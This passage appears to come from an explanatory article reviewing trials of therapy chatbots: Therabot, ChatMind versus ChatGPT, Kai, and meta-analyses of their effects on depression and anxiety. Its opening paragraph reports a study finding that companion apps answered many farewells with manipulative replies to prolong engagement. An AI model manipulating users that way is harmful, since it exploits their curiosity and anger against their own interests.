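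Finally, the chatbots differed, and a result for one companion may not carry over to another. Changing a chatbot's instructions can remove most of the relief, as the contrast between Jessie and the unemotional assistant shows. Jessie's conversations also ended after 15 minutes, while many commercial apps earn more when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that companion apps gave manipulative replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and users stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

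## Can a therapy chatbot reduce depression and anxiety?

Trials suggest that some therapy chatbots reduce depression modestly over weeks or months. The results for anxiety are less consistent.

Critics of reliance nudges usually cite the Therabot trial, which Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems.

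The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app sent the Therabot group daily prompts to talk to it. The prompts then stopped, but people could keep using the app for another four weeks.

### How Therabot worked

The Dartmouth team began developing Therabot in 2019 and spent more than 100,000 hours on it, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They fine-tuned a large language model, training it further on expert-written therapy dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The software sent each participant's message to the model along with the earlier conversation. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts or another serious risk, it displayed a button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line.

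Staff checked Therabot's replies only after it had sent them, and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. Participants sent roughly 26,000 messages. If Therabot answered each one, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That is a low rate, but one bad reply to a suicidal person could do a lot of harm.

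About 95% of the group used the chatbot. On average, they spent just over six hours with it and sent 260 messages, though individual totals ranged from one message to 1,557. They rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate theirs with a therapist. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

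### The size of the benefit

Dartmouth publicised average reductions among Therabot users of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety, and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are changes from the users' own scores before the trial. They don't show how much of the improvement Therabot caused, because people on the waitlist improved too.

The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse depression. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points in the waitlist group. Because the waitlist group also improved, the best estimate of the effect of access to Therabot is the difference between the groups, 3.71 points, which is slightly less than half of the Therabot group's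 improvement.

The paper's effect size for depression is larger than one might expect from these averages. It reports a Cohen's d of 0.85 to 0.90, a large effect by convention, but the researchers derived it from log-odds, a measure of how much Therabot improved people's odds of having milder symptoms. Dividing the 3.71-point difference by the standard deviation of the changes in score, about 5.95, gives a d of about 0.6, a medium effect. The paper does not report this second figure, which is calculated here from its published averages. If changes in score follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that about 73% of Therabot users improved more than the average person on the waitlist.

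That is still a worthwhile benefit. Heinz and colleagues consider a drop of 5 points clinically meaningful for an individual. The average Therabot user's score dropped by more than that, while the average for people on the waitlist dropped by slightly less.

The benefits for the other conditions are less certain. At eight weeks, the effect size (d) was 0.79 for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.26) and 0.63 for weight concerns (0.07 to 1.18). Therabot may therefore have helped people at risk of eating disorders a lot or hardly at all.

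### Criticisms of the trial

The trial's most important weakness is that it compared Therabot with a waitlist. In *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter published by MindSite News, the psychologist Linda Michaels pointed out that it usually helps to talk about one's problems, even to a pet or in a journal. A friendly chatbot with no training in therapy might have done as well as Therabot. The comparison with a waitlist is still useful in practice, because many people with depression would otherwise get no treatment. Heinz and colleagues themselves called for a trial with an active comparison group.

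Participants also knew whether they had Therabot, and they rated their own symptoms. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, argues that a fluent chatbot may raise people's expectations and so inflate the measured benefit. Trials of human therapy have a similar problem, since patients know whether they are seeing a therapist. Kabrel suggests comparing a therapy chatbot with one that converses normally but leaves out the therapy, so that the two groups' expectations are more alike.

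Michaels also objected that Therabot's developers had tested their own product. Random assignment and standard questionnaires limit how much a developer's hopes can affect the result, but they don't replace an independent trial. The concern has grown since publication because Jacobson and Heinz have co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* reported in July 2026 that Therabot was in beta testing and that several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start.

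Eight weeks is also too short to show whether people stay well. The benefit lasted through the second month, after the prompts had stopped, but participants could still use the chatbot. Kabrel wants at least 6 to 12 months of follow-up. Michaels adds that people seek more from therapy than symptom relief, such as better relationships and self-understanding, and those changes may take longer.

The participants had answered an online advertisement, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were probably more open to AI than most patients, so the results are a better guide to how Therabot would work for people who choose to download it than to whether a clinic should offer it to everyone.

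The Mental Elf notes that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Random assignment should have divided them fairly evenly between the groups, so the other treatment is unlikely to explain the difference between Therabot and the waitlist. However, some people who improved with Therabot were also receiving other care. Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out, which is unusually few for a trial of an app.

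The researchers were cautious about using the chatbot without supervision. When the results came out, Heinz said no generative AI was "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he described a more modest role, in which a patient leaves a therapy session with an exercise and the chatbot guides them through it.

### Comparisons with ChatGPT and group therapy

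A smaller trial addresses one of the questions the waitlist left open: whether a therapy chatbot helps more than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment into three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires.

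PHQ-9 scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire-only group. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. Kuta and colleagues acknowledge that even the PHQ-9 benefits were below 3.3 points, a common threshold for a difference that matters to patients.

The similar results suggest that much of the benefit may come from regularly talking about one's problems, feeling heard or expecting to improve, rather than from a particular kind of therapy. But the trial was too small to show that the chatbots were equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.6-point advantage for ChatMind to a 2.2-point advantage for ChatGPT, and either difference would be almost as large as the whole benefit.

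Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and more than a third of all participants did not complete the final survey. The researchers recruited some participants through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and participants viewed AI therapy very favourably from the start, which might have increased the apparent benefit of both chatbots.

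In a much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, weekly human-led group therapy or a waitlist. Kai combines generated conversation with structured exercises from several kinds of therapy. At the end, Kai users' depression scores had improved by 1.99 points more than the waitlist group's. Their anxiety scores, on a 21-point scale, had improved by about 2.2 points more than either other group's.

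Kai's results look less impressive in the scores for each group. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores and seems to describe the same trial, though it counts 977 students. Average anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai's users, from 7.2 to 6.3, while it rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from other students getting worse. Protecting people from worsening anxiety is a real benefit, but it differs from the large recovery that "outperformed group therapy" might suggest.

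The group therapy may also have been a weak comparison. Groups had about 20 members and met once a week, and members' anxiety worsened as much as that of students on the waitlist. Kai was available at any hour, and students spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it. For depression, Kai had no statistically significant advantage over group therapy after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai's maker, according to HCPLive, so this trial has the same conflict of interest as Therabot's.

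Three months after the programme ended, the Kai group was still doing better than the waitlist group on both anxiety and depression, although only 64% of students answered the survey at that point. The Therabot trial did not follow its participants for that long.

Lonely students benefited more. The estimated reduction in anxiety was 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 among those with low loneliness. The loneliest students also wrote about twice as much to Kai as the least lonely, and students who sent more messages improved more. This could mean that heavy use helps lonely people, in which case interrupting it might take away some of the benefit. But Shoshani and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to use Kai more, so students may have kept writing because they found it helpful.

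### What the wider evidence adds

Studies without a comparison group can make chatbots look much more effective than these trials do. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health. Depression fell by a d of 0.93 in ten weeks, even though the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding. The waitlist group in the Therabot trial had no chatbot, but it also improved, with a before-and-after effect of about 0.7 (the average improvement divided by its standard deviation).

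Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, show smaller benefits than the Therabot trial. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published by Yuan, Dong and colleagues in November 2026, combined ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. Chatbots using cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression (d = 0.40) but had no significant effect on anxiety (d = 0.03). The researchers suggest that the anxiety result may be because only one of the chatbots used exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear.

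Eight of the ten chatbots selected replies from an existing set instead of generating new ones, and Therabot's trial was not among the ten. Results varied so widely that the researchers estimate the effect in a new setting could range from a very large reduction in depression to a small increase. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one product. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

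*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), another recent meta-analysis, combined 20 trials of generative AI. It found a small average reduction in depression (0.21 standard deviations), which was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method, and no significant reduction in anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. The two analyses combined different trials with different comparison groups, so the smaller average here doesn't mean that newer chatbots work worse than older ones.

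Some trials have found no clear benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy from Britain's National Health Service. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The researchers randomised only 76 people and lost contact with 30 of them, so they could easily have missed a benefit. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce depression or anxiety among new and expectant mothers over a year.

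### From therapy chatbots to other chatbots

A good result for Therabot is not direct evidence about Replika or ChatGPT. Experts wrote Therabot's training dialogues, and staff read its replies and contacted participants when something went wrong. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that Kai's software flagged as high-risk. An ordinary companion user may have no one checking the replies. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the Dartmouth researchers' own warning that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

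Kuta and colleagues' trial is more relevant to general-purpose assistants, because it tested ChatGPT itself without clinical supervision. It suggests that talking to ChatGPT about one's troubles can briefly ease depression, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The researchers reported no harmful incidents, but they assigned only 60 people to ChatGPT, so a serious harm affecting as many as 5% of users could have been missed by chance. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and asked for three conversations a week, which is very different from turning to a chatbot every time one feels bad.

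Even Kai, whose loneliest users gained the most, combined emotional support with prompts and daily exercises that encouraged students to notice the people they could turn to outside the app. This resembles one of the gentler reliance nudges. The trial did not test Kai without those features, so it can't show whether they increased or reduced the benefit.
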